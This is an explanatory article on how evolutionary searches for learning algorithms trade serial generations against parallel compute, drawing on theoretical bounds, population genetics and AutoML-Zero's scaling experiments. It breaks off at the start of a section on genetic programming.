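# Serial generations and parallel compute in evolutionary search for learning algorithms

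## The parts of an evolutionary search and its two budgets

An evolutionary search looks for good designs by a process resembling biological evolution. It keeps a stock of candidates and repeatedly makes altered copies of them, tests the copies and throws out the ones that do badly. The designs can be anything a computer can both alter and score, such as a timetable, the shape of a wing or a piece of code. If they are learning algorithms, the search automates a part of machine-learning research that people have mostly done by hand.

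A learning algorithm is a procedure that turns data into a model, meaning a program that makes predictions or chooses actions. The model contains adjustable numbers, and the learning algorithm determines how they change as examples come in. Gradient descent, the best-known learning algorithm, moves each number a little in the direction that reduces the error. A search needs the algorithm in a form that a computer can edit, such as a short program. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), for example, splits the program into three functions: one prepares the memory, one makes a prediction, and one adjusts the memory once the right answer is available. Changing a line in the third function produces a different learning algorithm, which may train models better, worse or not at all.

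### One generation with five candidates

Suppose the best algorithm so far trains a classifier to tell cats from dogs with 70% accuracy. The search makes five copies of the algorithm and mutates each one, either by changing some of the code at random or by having a language model rewrite part of it. Copy A gets a larger step size. Copy B rescales every update to the same length. Copy C loses the line that computes the error, copy D adds noise to the images, and the mutation in copy E changes a constant that has no effect.

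The next step is fitness evaluation. Each candidate gets one test, which trains a fresh classifier with the mutated algorithm and scores it on images not used in training. With five machines, all the tests run at once and finish in an hour. A scores 66%, B 74%, C 50% (no better than guessing), D 71% and E 70%. The last step is selection. In the simplest version, only the best candidate stays, so B becomes the parent of the next five copies. This ends the round, or generation.

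The hour of training is hard to skip. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) evolved algorithms that learn from rewards. They argue that a small edit to such an algorithm can change how it learns so much that only complete training runs reveal its quality. In their search, a new candidate replaces the weakest member of the population if it scores at least the population's average, which is a more lenient rule than "keep the best". Under either rule, the next generation has to wait for the scores, because they determine which programs the search copies.

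Waiting for the first generation's results makes some improvements easier to find. In the example, noise helped a little when copy D added it, and adding noise to B's rescaling might lift accuracy to 75%. The second generation can produce that program from its parent with one mutation. The first generation would have needed two mutations in a single copy, with no evidence that either helped.

### Counting evaluations and counting hours

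The number of candidates that a search tests at the same time in one generation is its breadth, $N$. Its serial depth, $T$, is the number of generations that must follow one another because each uses the results of the last. If the breadth stays the same throughout, the total number of fitness evaluations is

$$C = T \times N.$$

In *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, Xing, He and colleagues (2026) use this identity for searches in which a language model proposes the candidates. They point out that once the model, prompt, starting program and scoring are fixed, the split between $T$ and $N$ is the only choice left at a given budget.

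The clock follows a different rule. A worker is a processor, or a group of processors, that carries out one fitness evaluation at a time. It can be a single ordinary processor core or something far more expensive: Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, trained each candidate on eight data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). The evaluation latency, $L$, is the wall-clock time that one fitness evaluation takes and that extra workers do not shorten. Since no generation can start before the previous one has finished,

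$$\text{wall-clock time} \geq T \times L.$$

Breadth does not appear in this formula, but the formula gives only the lower limit on running time. A search reaches that limit when every candidate has a free worker, all tests take equally long and making new candidates takes no time. With $W$ workers for $N$ candidates, the tests of one generation run in $N/W$ batches (rounded up) that each take $L$, so breadth also adds to the running time when there are too few workers.

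The experiment by Sygkounas and colleagues shows roughly how large that extra wait can be. They ran 10 generations, with 24 new candidates per generation in each island (a separate population), and tested every candidate with 25 training runs, five on each of five simulated control tasks. One generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs, so the whole search took about 300 hours, or 12.5 days. Each generation had at least 600 training runs and used 120 GPU-hours, an average of at most 12 minutes of GPU time per run. Most of the 30 hours was therefore probably queueing rather than $L$. A bigger cluster would have reduced the queueing, but on a cluster of any size the search would still have had to wait for the longest training run in each of the 10 generations.

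Theorists of evolutionary algorithms keep two counts for much the same reason. In *Adaptive Population Models for Offspring Populations and Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms*, Lässig and Sudholt (2011) measure parallel time as the number of generations, and sequential time as the number of fitness evaluations, until the search first tests an optimal solution. In *Offspring Population Size Matters when Comparing Evolutionary Algorithms with Self-Adjusting Mutation Rates*, Rodionova, Antonov and colleagues (2019) divide the number of evaluations by the number of offspring per generation to get the number of generations, which they note is the figure to look at when the tests within a generation run in parallel.

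Now take a search that can afford 10,000 fitness evaluations of one hour each, with a worker for every candidate in a generation. It can spend them in very different ways:

| Generations ($T$) | Breadth ($N$) | Total compute | Least wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 worker-hours | 1 hour |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 worker-hours | 100 hours (about 4 days) |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 worker-hours | 10,000 hours (about 14 months) |

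If workers rent at a flat hourly rate, the total cost is the same however many run at once. Someone with enough money can finish 14 months of work in an hour by renting enough workers at once, but then none of that work can build on earlier results.

With $T = 1$, they give up exactly that. If the search draws its 10,000 candidates independently, it is random search, which people who sample answers from a language model call best-of-$N$. Selection happens once, at the end, and no score influences any other candidate. A single worker testing the same candidates one at a time would also need 14 months, but the serial depth would still be 1, because depth comes from tests that depend on earlier results.

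With $N = 1$, the search is purely sequential. It makes one change, tests it, and keeps or reverts it before trying another. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes the same choice between parallel and sequential search for hyperparameters, the settings of a training run such as its step size. Parallel search takes only as long as one training run but needs many machines. According to the paper, sequential optimisation needs few machines and in general finds the best settings, but is often unfeasible when each run is long. The paper's own method, population-based training, tries to get some of the benefits of both by selecting among models while they are still training.

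How far can a search make up for fewer generations by testing more candidates in each one, and how much extra compute does that take? If testing more candidates can replace only some of the generations, does the time it takes to run tests one after another limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves, however much compute they have?

### What serial depth does not measure

The number of evaluations in a search does not by itself determine its serial depth. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) studied searches in which a language model edits programs. They write the budget as seeds times iterations, with up to 40 seeds of 200 iterations, or 8,000 candidates. This has the same form as $C = T \times N$, but their "width" is the number of independent runs, not the number of candidates per generation. A good program from one run never becomes a parent in another,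 so the largest budget is spent on 40 separate searches, each 200 steps deep with one candidate per step, and the best result is kept. Running more searches in parallel usefully raises the chance of a lucky run, but it does not give any generation more candidates to select from. The comparison group also contained 8,000 programs, but its serial depth was 1 because all of them were drawn from the task description alone.

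Equal numbers of evaluations also don't imply equal compute, although they do in the table above, which assumes that every test takes one worker-hour. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured how many tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, each candidate used. One candidate in an evolutionary run used between about 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the task and the search method, while one independently drawn program used 4,000 to 6,000. The two groups of 8,000 candidates therefore differed in token use by a factor of about six. Most of the difference comes from the prompt, which in an evolutionary run includes the program being revised and part of the archive of earlier programs, and grows as the run goes on.

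Xing and colleagues found a much smaller effect. At a fixed number of model calls, their compute varied by less than 15% across depths, probably because their simplest search shows the model one parent program at a time. The assumption behind the table is therefore sometimes fair, but it needs checking case by case. Both sets of measurements also leave out the compute used for testing. When a test involves training a model, testing is likely to use most of the compute, and the amount can change without any change in depth. If Sygkounas and colleagues had used 50 training runs per candidate instead of 25, their testing compute would have doubled, but the serial depth would have stayed at 10 and, with enough GPUs, the latency would have stayed about the same.

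The number of ancestors behind the winner is another separate quantity. A line of descent is the chain of parents that leads from the start of a search to one final candidate. *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats* (2011) describes simulations that evolved a population of 300 artificial organisms for 50,000 generations. The experimenters found the line of descent by tracing the fittest organism's ancestors back to the beginning. The lines of all 300 final organisms had almost certainly merged into one when traced back a thousand generations. Every other branch also used evaluations but had died out by the end.

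In searches for learning algorithms, the surviving line of descent can be very short. Xia and colleagues started from GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models by reinforcement learning, and tested 63 variants of it. They report that the search selected three parents in each of 21 rounds, which fits a serial depth of 21 and a breadth of three if each parent had one child. The best variant is four steps from GRPO, and along those steps the weighted benchmark score went from 47.8 to 48.1, fell to 44.2, and then rose to 50.9 and 52.5. The search reached the best variant only because it kept a parent that scored worse than GRPO. The lines were longer in *AgentGA* (2026), where AI agents inherit and extend code solutions over as many as 20 iterations. There, the best final solution was a median of 12.5 inheriting generations from the start, and 17 at most.

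All 21 rounds of the GRPO search count toward its elapsed time, because nobody could have picked out the four useful steps in advance and the rounds spent on other branches took just as long. Still, since the successful line was only four steps long, a search that tested many more children per round might have reached the same variant in four rounds and avoided most of the wait. This is uncertain because the prompts for new variants included notes on what had worked and failed in other branches, and a search only four rounds old would have had fewer rounds of notes to draw on.

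## What extra workers add to one generation, in theory

How much a search gains from testing more children per generation depends on how mutations change fitness. In the easiest case to calculate, each child's fitness equals its parent's plus an independent random change, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the search tests $N$ children and keeps only the best, the gain from one generation is the largest of the $N$ changes.

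### The best of N draws

The chance that a single change exceeds $x$ standard deviations shrinks roughly like $e^{-x^2/2}$, and the best of $N$ changes tends to lie near the level that one change in $N$ exceeds. Setting $e^{-x^2/2} = 1/N$ and solving for $x$ gives

$$\text{expected gain} \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

This estimate is a little too high. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) gives a correction term, which at $N = 10{,}000$ lowers the estimate from 4.29 to 3.87 standard deviations, close to the true value of 3.85. There seems to be no exact formula for general $N$, according to *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls* (2019), but the values are easy to compute. For five candidates, as in the cats-and-dogs example, the best draw is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

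| Breadth ($N$) | $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ | Expected gain, in units of $\sigma$ | Gain relative to $N = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.40 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 | 8.1 |
| 10,000 | 4.29 | 3.85 | 9.7 |

The gain in the first row is 0.40 rather than zero because the search keeps the parent whenever the only child is worse, which happens half the time.

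So in this model 10,000 workers achieve in one generation about what one worker achieves in ten. Doubling the gain of a 100-candidate generation would take a generation of about two million. Spreading the 10,000 one-hour tests from the previous section over more generations raises the total gain but lowers the gain per hour. One generation of 10,000 candidates improves fitness by 3.85σ in one hour, 100 generations of 100 candidates improve it by 251σ in 100 hours, and 10,000 generations of one candidate improve it by about 3,990σ in 14 months.

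These figures depend on assumptions that don't hold in real searches. One is that the children's changes are independent of each other. If they are correlated, the best child exceeds the average by less, and when every pair of changes has a correlation of 0.75, the gain at any breadth is half of what the table shows. Another is that the variance stays the same from one generation to the next, however good the parent has become. This overstates the gains from deep searches, because few algorithms can improve by thousands of standard deviations.

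The least realistic assumption is that offspring fitness is centred on the parent's, so that half of all mutations help. Desai and Fisher point out in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection* (2007) that the vast majority of mutations in organisms are neutral or harmful. Most random edits to a working program probably also do nothing or break it.

This has a geometric cause even when the fitness function is perfectly smooth. Suppose fitness depends only on the distance to one best point in a space with many dimensions. A random step then goes almost entirely sideways, which leads slightly further away from the best point, and the loss grows with the square of the step's length. *The Quantum Sphere* (2026) lists the standard figures for this problem. At the step size that gives the fastest progress, 27% of mutations help, but only 20% do when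 steps are a bit over a third longer. *Carry-over effects and fitness trade-offs in marine life histories* contains a similar model for organisms with many traits, in which the effects of mutations are roughly normally distributed, with a negative mean that falls with the square of the mutation's size.

Suppose the average mutation lowers fitness by 2σ, and about one in 44 raises it. The best of 10 children is then on average 0.46σ worse than the parent, and the search usually keeps the parent. The best of 100 is on average 0.51σ better, and the best of 10,000 is 1.85σ better. The number of children matters more here than in the symmetric case, because a small generation often produces no improvement.

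A wide generation can also use larger mutations, since only one of them has to work. On the distance problem, with suitably scaled units, the best of $N$ children with step size $s$ gains about $c_N s - s^2/2$, where $c_N$ is the expected gain from the table above. The first term is the gain from selection, and the second is the loss from sideways movement. The best step size is $s = c_N$, which gives a gain of $c_N^2/2$. This grows roughly like $\ln N$, faster than the $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ of the fixed-size case. In these units a single worker gains 0.20 per generation, 100 workers gain 3.1 and 10,000 gain 7.4, so 10,000 workers are about 37 times as fast as one. This holds only if the number of dimensions is large compared with the step size, which grows with $N$, but the logarithm also appears in much more general results.

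### Waiting for a rare improvement

Often the size of the gain matters less than whether there is one. Suppose each mutation has a small probability $p$ of improving the algorithm and otherwise does nothing useful. A generation of $N$ independent candidates contains at least one improvement with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^N,$$

and the search waits on average for one divided by this probability. The next table gives the wait for $p = 0.0001$. With one-hour tests and a worker for each candidate, the number of generations is also the number of hours.

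| Breadth ($N$) | Chance of success per generation | Expected generations | Expected evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 100.5 | 10,050 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 10.5 | 10,508 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.6 | 15,819 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 1.0 | 100,005 |

Up to 1,000 workers, the speedup is almost linear: $N$ workers cut the number of generations by a factor of almost $N$, and total compute hardly rises. With 10,000 workers, which is $1/p$, the search finishes in an hour and a half and compute has gone up by 58%, still a modest increase for that speed. Workers beyond that are nearly useless, because no search can finish in less than one generation. As a rule of thumb, adding workers is worthwhile until $N$ is about $1/p$.

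Testing more mutations at once therefore helps more on harder problems. If one mutation in 100 helps, testing more than a few hundred at once adds little, but if one in a million helps, a million workers can all be useful. A search usually gets harder as it goes on, because it finds the easy improvements first, so the best number to test at once tends to rise over time.

The number of candidates per generation can be set without knowing $p$ in advance. Lässig and Sudholt analysed a scheme that starts with one candidate and doubles the number after every generation that fails. The expected wait is less than $\log_2(1/p) + 2$ generations, and the expected number of evaluations is at most $2/p$. For $p = 0.0001$, the expected wait is at most about 15 generations instead of 10,000, for no more than twice the compute. After a success, the number of candidates can drop back to one. A second version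 only halves it, which can work better if the next improvement is about as hard to find as the last.

If a search needs 50 improvements in sequence instead of just one, each with $p = 0.0001$, a single worker with one-hour tests takes about 57 years. With 10,000 workers, the search takes about 79 hours. Adding more workers saves at most another 29 hours, unless a single child sometimes contains two improvements.

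Such children exist, but they are rare. If the two improvements are independent, a child has both with probability $p^2$, or one in 100 million, so a search needs about 100 million workers to take two steps per generation reliably. Three steps take a trillion. In general, finding $k$ particular improvements in one child needs a breadth of about $(1/p)^k$, which means that

$$k \approx \frac{\ln N}{\ln(1/p)}.$$

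Workers shorten the wait for the next step almost in proportion to their number, up to $1/p$ workers. Beyond that, more workers can help only by letting the search skip steps, and the number of steps skipped grows with the logarithm of $N$.

### A lower limit on generations

Lehre and Sudholt (2019) proved in *Parallel Black-Box Complexity with Tail Bounds* that no algorithm can avoid the logarithm for a broad class of searches.

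In their model, candidates are strings of $n$ bits, and the algorithm learns about a string only by testing it. Each round tests $\lambda$ strings at once ($\lambda$ is their symbol for $N$), and the choice of these strings can depend only on scores from earlier rounds. The algorithm must also be unary, meaning it makes each new string by altering a single earlier one, and unbiased, meaning it treats ones and zeros alike, and all positions alike. Within these rules it can store every earlier result, go back to any old string and change its mutation rate at any time.

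If the function has a single best string, and $\lambda$ is at most $e^{\sqrt{n}}$, every such algorithm needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{\lambda n}{\ln \lambda} + n\log n$$

evaluations. "On the order of" means up to a constant factor. Dividing by $\lambda$ gives the least number of generations:

$$\frac{n}{\ln \lambda} + \frac{n\log n}{\lambda}.$$

The second term shrinks in proportion to the number of workers, but the first shrinks only with the logarithm of that number, so the first term makes up nearly all of the total when $\lambda$ is large.

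The proof is similar to the argument about children with two improvements. Once the search is fairly close to the target, the chance that a child gets $z$ bits closer than any earlier string falls exponentially with $z$, however many bits the mutation flips. The best of $\lambda$ children therefore gets closer by at most about $\ln\lambda$ bits. The search must correct a number of bits proportional to $n$, so it needs on the order of $n/\ln\lambda$ rounds.

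The cut-off point is the breadth at which linear speedup ends, and it differs a lot between problems. Theorists mostly use two simple test functions. OneMax counts the ones in a string, so any flip from zero to one helps. LeadingOnes counts only the ones before the first zero, so it rises only when a mutation flips that zero and leaves the ones before it unchanged.

For OneMax, the cut-off point is on the order of $\ln n \times \ln\ln n$. With $n = 10{,}000$ this is $9.2 \times 2.2$, or about 20, ignoring the unknown constant. For LeadingOnes it is on the order of $n$, or 10,000. The $1/p$ rule explains most of the difference. On LeadingOnes, the chance that a mutation helps is around $1/n$ throughout. On OneMax, it starts high and falls to around $1/n$ only when one wrong bit is left. Averaged over all the bits, a single worker needs about $\ln n$ tests to find an improvement. With one worker,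 LeadingOnes takes on the order of $n^2$ tests, roughly a thousand times as many as OneMax at this length, but it can also use about 500 times as many workers efficiently.

Adding workers past the cut-off point still saves time, but with diminishing returns. For OneMax with $n = 10{,}000$, ignoring constants, the formula gives about 3,100 generations at a breadth of 100, about 1,100 at 10,000 and about 720 at a million. From the first to the last, the number of workers grows 10,000-fold while the number of generations falls by a factor of about four.

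The theory establishes how the number of rounds scales much better than it establishes the number itself. Lehre and Sudholt proved a lower limit with an explicit constant, $n/(60\ln\lambda)$ rounds, which is only 18 for $n = \lambda = 10{,}000$. They also describe an algorithm that matches the formula up to a constant, but their guarantee for it in the same case is about 6,200 rounds. A search finishes faster than the explicit limit only with exponentially small probability, and the result still holds if there are very many acceptable targets. It therefore also covers the time to reach a local optimum (a string that no small change improves), provided there are not too many local optima, and Lehre and Sudholt apply it to practical problems such as packing a knapsack and colouring a graph.

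The optimal algorithm flips more bits per child when it has more workers. With 10,000 workers and half the bits still wrong, it flips about five, compared with one at the usual setting. When the number of workers $\lambda$ is large, a search that keeps the usual mutation rate needs about $\ln\ln\lambda$ times as many generations on OneMax. Adding workers without changing the rest of the search therefore gives somewhat less speedup than the theory allows.

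Rodionova and colleagues tested breadths from 5 to 3,200 on OneMax, with strings of 10,000 to 100,000 bits. For each algorithm and string length, the total number of evaluations, averaged over 100 runs per setting, rose with every increase in breadth. But running time was more predictable in wider searches, with its standard deviation falling from 10–15% of the mean at a breadth of 5 to about 1% at 3,200.

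### What a ranking can reveal

A different argument gives a similar curve without requiring that each child have one parent. It is based on how much information a search can gain in one generation. Many evolutionary algorithms use scores only to compare candidates, so the only information they gain is which candidates did better. *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms* (Teytaud and Gelly, 2006) uses this fact to derive limits on the speed of all algorithms that use scores this way. *Lower bounds for evolution strategies using VC-dimension* (Teytaud and Fournier, 2008) gives much tighter limits for large populations.

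Finding one target among $M$ possible ones takes $\log_2 M$ yes-or-no answers, or bits of information. If selection in one generation can turn out in $K$ different ways, the generation supplies at most $\log_2 K$ bits. The number of generations must therefore be at least about

$$\frac{\log_2 M}{\log_2 K}.$$

A search that picks the better half of $\lambda$ candidates gains at most $\lambda$ bits per generation, because there are at most $2^\lambda$ subsets to pick from. On a reasonably simple fitness function, most of those subsets can never be the winning ones when $\lambda$ is large. If fitness depends on the distance to a target, for instance, the winners are always the candidates inside some sphere around it, and spheres can pick out only a small fraction of the subsets. Without this restriction, the argument would allow linear speedup for any number of candidates.

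The VC-dimension measures this restriction. It is the largest number of points that the winning regions (here, spheres) can split in every possible way, and for spheres in $d$ dimensions it is $d + 1$. When $\lambda$ is no larger than the VC-dimension $V$, there can be $2^\lambda$ outcomes. When $\lambda$ is larger, Sauer's lemma limits the number to $\lambda^V$, which is $V\log_2\lambda$ bits. The limit on speedup therefore grows linearly with $\lambda$ up to about the dimension of the problem, and logarithmically after that.

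With 100 dimensions, going from 50 candidates to 100 doubles the limit from 50 bits per generation to 100. A slightly sharper form of the lemma gives a limit of about 815 bits for 10,000 candidates and 1,490 for a million, so that hundredfold increase in candidates less than doubles the limit.

These limits are upper bounds, but Teytaud and Fournier show that a search can get near them in one case. Their algorithm looks for a target in a $d$-dimensional cube by testing two points along each axis, one on either side of the centre. Comparing the two shows which half contains the target, so one generation of $2d$ tests halves the range in every dimension. In 100 dimensions, 14 generations of 200 tests locate the target to within a thousandth of the cube's side. A search that tests one point at a time needs on the order of $d$ times as many generations. *Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms Performing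 Pairwise Comparisons* derives the same pattern for two other popular methods, differential evolution and particle swarm optimisation. The speed-up grows linearly with the number of workers up to about the dimension, and logarithmically beyond it. The paper also proposes settings for both methods that reach the limits.

The dimension of a search for learning algorithms is hard to determine, because a program has no fixed number of coordinates and a few lines may matter much more than the rest. If only ten independent choices affect the result, then by this argument returns should start to diminish at around ten candidates per generation. If thousands do, a large cluster could still be well below that point.

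### Large populations of organisms

Population geneticists found a similar logarithm when they studied how much faster larger populations adapt. Desai and Fisher model $N$ organisms that each inherit all their genes from one parent. Beneficial mutations arise at a rate $U_b$ per organism per generation, and each raises the growth rate by $s$. In a small population, these mutations are so rare that one spreads through the whole population before the next begins to spread. Desai and Fisher calculate the speed of adaptation in this case as $NU_b s^2$, so a population ten times larger adapts ten times faster.

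In a large population, many beneficial mutations spread at once in different families. Without sex they cannot combine, so most of them disappear when another family wins. Only new mutations in the fittest few organisms make a lasting difference, and a larger population has little direct effect on how fast these arise. The speed becomes roughly

$$\frac{2s^2\ln(Ns)}{\ln^2(s/U_b)}.$$

If each beneficial mutation raises fitness by 1% ($s = 0.01$) and one organism in 100,000 gets one per generation ($U_b = 10^{-5}$), increasing the population $N$ from a million to a billion makes adaptation only 1.75 times faster. The fittest organisms are ahead of the average by about $2\ln(Ns)/\ln(s/U_b)$ beneficial mutations. This formula has almost the same form as the one for the number of steps that a wide generation can skip. When beneficial mutations differ in size, as in *The Speed of Adaptation in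 Large Asexual Populations*, the speed also grows with the logarithm of $N$ at first, and even more slowly as $N$ increases further.

Despite the resemblance, the delay in biology has a different cause. In the example with a million organisms, a mutation takes about 900 generations to take over the population because a 1% advantage spreads slowly. A search on computers can avoid this delay by copying its best candidate to every worker immediately.

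### Searches that escape the limits, and problems where breadth hurts

Lehre and Sudholt's theorem leaves out crossover, also called recombination, which makes a child from two or more parents. With crossover, a search could solve OneMax on 10,000 bits in two generations, whereas the formula for one-parent searches gives about 1,100, up to a constant factor. In the first generation, the search tests any string together with all 10,000 strings that differ from it in one bit, and the scores show which flips help. In the second, it combines all the helpful flips and reaches the optimum. This method depends on improvements adding up. On LeadingOnes, the same first generation would reveal only one useful flip, because no other flip raises the score until that one is in place.

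Crossover also helps on the distance problem. *Mutation Strength Adaptation of the (μ/μ_I, λ)-ES for Large Population Sizes* (2024) analyses a search that averages its best $\mu$ candidates to make the next parent. Averaging cancels out much of the sideways movement and divides the resulting loss of progress by $\mu$. With the best step size, progress per generation grows roughly in proportion to $\mu$, until the population is about as large as the number of dimensions. Sex has a comparable effect in organisms. According to *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, competition between beneficial mutations can drastically slow adaptation in asexual populations, and recombination can speed it up. How far this carries over to learning algorithms depends on how often two improvements to a program still work when combined.

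The theorem also doesn't cover searches that use gradients. A gradient gives the direction to change every adjustable number at once, so the search doesn't have to find that direction by trial and error. Gradients can work for a setting such as the step size, but deleting a line of code has no gradient.

The third omission is prior knowledge. An unbiased search treats all changes alike, but a researcher, or a language model that proposes the changes, has some idea of which are likely to help. Suppose this raises $p$ from one in 10,000 to one in 100. With 100 workers, finding an improvement then takes 1.6 generations on average instead of 100. The number of workers worth using to find a single improvement falls from 10,000 to about 100, but larger clusters become useful for finding two improvements in one child, which now takes about 10,000 candidates instead of 100 million. Good proposals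 can therefore reduce both the number of serial generations and the amount of compute a search needs.

On some problems, testing more offspring at once drastically increases the number of generations needed. Lehre and Sudholt mention functions with this property, constructed by Jansen and colleagues. To see how this can happen, suppose one mutation in 10 gives a small improvement that leads towards the optimum, and one in 1,000 gives a large improvement that leads to a dead end. A search that tests one offspring at a time will find the small improvement first 99% of the time. A search that tests 10,000 at once and keeps the best will almost certainly find the large improvement in its first generation and get stuck.

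A milder version of this problem may affect searches for learning algorithms. The best variant in the GRPO search described earlier came from a parent that scored worse than GRPO. If that search had tested thousands of children per round and kept only the highest scorer, it would almost certainly have discarded that parent.

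## Searches that change programs at random

The shorter a fitness test is, the more generations fit into a day. AutoML-Zero, which a team at Google ran in 2019, went further than almost any other search for learning algorithms in shortening its tests. It had no language model to suggest changes, so every improvement came from random edits and selection.

### Billions of very short tests

The search started from empty programs and filled them from a set of 65 simple operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a vector by a matrix. Real and colleagues chose operations that people typically learn by the end of high school. They left out derivatives, so the search could use gradient descent only by building it from these operations.

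The main experiment used 10,000 workers, each an ordinary processor core with its own population of 100 programs. Workers occasionally exchanged some of their programs. For five days, each worker repeated the same cycle. It deleted its oldest program, drew 10 programs at random and picked the one with the best score, a method called tournament selection. It copied the winner and, nine times out of ten, mutated the copy. A mutation inserted or removed an instruction, changed one of an instruction's arguments, or replaced a whole function with random instructions. The worker then trained and scored the copy on small image-classification tasks and added it to the population.

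Real and colleagues report a speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second per core. At that speed, a worker could complete 0.9 to 4.3 billion cycles in five days. If each test took an hour, it could complete 120 in the same time.

The true serial depth was lower than the number of cycles, because the stated speed includes programs that the worker recognised as duplicates or stopped testing early. The speed also depends on how much training each test involves. In a smaller experiment, one core ran 100 billion training steps in about 12 hours, or 2.3 million per second. The longest tests in the main experiment had 80,000 steps (10 tasks with 10 passes through 800 examples), so a core working at that rate could finish about 29 of them per second, or 12.5 million in five days. That is still 100,000 times as many as it could finish if each test took an hour.

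A cycle also doesn't always use the result of the one before, because a new program has only a one-in-ten chance of being in the next tournament. But even the best program disappears after about 100 cycles, and its code survives only in copies. Leaving aside arrivals from other workers, a billion cycles therefore require a line of descent at least 10 million copies long.

Real and colleagues repeated the main experiment 20 times. In 13 cases, the resulting program was better than a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent at telling apart pairs of image classes that the search had not used. On full-size images, the best program reached 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for the neural network and 77.7% for logistic regression, a simpler standard method. The search had rediscovered several known techniques, including rescaling gradients to a fixed length and combining the weights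 from all training steps. Removing the second technique lowered accuracy by 4.1 points. A two-layer network was a weak baseline even in 2020, though, and the search could not express some techniques that the best image classifiers relied on, such as convolution.

### The price of doing without generations

Real and colleagues tested random search, which has no serial depth. To make success more likely, they fixed the length of the programs and allowed only the operations that a known solution needs. Even on the easiest tasks, which involved linear regression (predicting a number from a weighted sum of inputs), only about one random program in ten million did at least as well as a regression trained by gradient descent.

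With the same total number of tests, evolution found acceptable programs five times as often. Each evolutionary run tested 10,000 programs on one worker, so about one run in 200 succeeded. The comparison slightly understates evolution's advantage, because a run counted as at most one success even if it found several acceptable programs.

Evolution's fivefold advantage is modest for someone with many workers. Ten million workers could test ten million random programs in a single round and would find one acceptable program on average. Evolution needs only two million tests to find one, but these are split into 200 runs, each with up to 10,000 tests done in sequence. On this task, testing more programs in parallel could therefore replace nearly all the sequential testing, using five times the compute.

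Harder tasks require far more search. Across four kinds of linear task, evolution's advantage over random search grew as acceptable programs became rarer. On non-linear tasks, random search found no solutions. Evolution with 1,000 workers did, and when each program had to learn 100 different tasks, it produced backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients in a neural network. Real and colleagues attribute evolution's success to intermediate discoveries that later programs could build on. They estimate that without the restrictions on length and operations, good programs can be as rare as one in a trillion even for a trivial task.

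### From one worker to 1,000

Real and colleagues also measured the effect of adding workers while keeping the running time the same. One set of experiments stopped each worker after 100 billion training steps, which took about 12 hours. Another ran for five days. Both used small images and a short list of operations, with 100 repeats of each setting except the largest, which had 30. The table gives the results for the full search method.

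| Running time | Workers | Mean accuracy of best program | Runs that beat logistic regression | Runs that beat a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1 | 0.684 | 3% | 0% |
| 12 hours | 10 | 0.693 | 23% | 3% |
| 12 hours | 100 | 0.707 | 59% | 11% |
| 5 days | 10 | 0.705 | – | 0% |
| 5 days | 100 | 0.714 | – | 10% |
| 5 days | 1,000 | 0.738 | – | 53% |

Each tenfold increase in workers raised accuracy by between 0.9 and 2.4 points. The gains show no sign of shrinking within this range, although a point of accuracy may be harder to gain at some levels than at others.

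The table doesn't show how much a longer search would have helped, because the five-day and 12-hour experiments differed in more than running time. The neural network used for comparison scored 0.750 in the five-day set and only 0.729 in the 12-hour set. Ten workers for five days use the same compute as 100 workers for 12 hours, and the two reached almost the same accuracy, 0.705 and 0.707, but this isn't enough to conclude that more workers can replace a longer search one for one. A fair test would have changed only the duration.

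More workers could help because they build on each other's programs, or simply because more attempts mean more chances of a lucky one. Real and colleagues did not compare one large search with several smaller independent ones, but a rough calculation from their figures is possible. If a five-day search with 100 workers succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of ten such searches succeeds with probability

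$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

One search with 1,000 cooperating workers succeeded 53% of the time, with a margin of error of 18 points. Mean accuracy leads to the same conclusion. The results with 100 workers had a standard deviation of about 0.015, so the best of ten such searches would average about 0.737, close to the 0.738 that the large search reached. In the 12-hour experiments, separate searches even look better than one large search. At least one of ten searches with 10 workers each would beat logistic regression 93% of the time, compared with 59% for a single search with 100 workers, with a margin of error of 10 points on the latter figure.

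These comparisons are rough. The 10% success rate has a margin of 6 points, so the chance that at least one of ten independent searches succeeds could be between 34% and 82%. The calculation also favours separate searches a little, because it takes the highest of ten noisy scores. When Real and colleagues tested complete isolation directly, with a simpler version of the method, 1,000 workers did slightly worse without exchanging programs (0.703) than with exchange (0.707). Perhaps a worker gains something from exchanging programs with a few dozen others but little from hundreds more. Still, the results give no evidence that 1,000 workers achieve more in one search than in ten separate searches.

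The benefit of repeating a search depends on how often a single search succeeds. When Real and colleagues allowed little training time, all 30 of their searches found algorithms that shrink the step size during training, so one search would have been enough. When they allowed few training examples, only 8 of 30 searches found a useful way of adding noise. At that rate, at least one of five independent searches would find it about 79% of the time.

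### Small populations and long runs

The question of breadth against depth came up before these searches, in genetic programming, which evolves programs or formulas, usually by crossover as well as mutation. The standard advice in the 1990s was to use large populations for few generations. Gathercole and Ross (1997) argued against this in *Small Populations over Many Generations can beat Large Populations over Few Generations in Genetic Programming*, and *An Investigation of Supervised Learning in Genetic Programming* (Gathercole, 1998) presents the experiments in detail.

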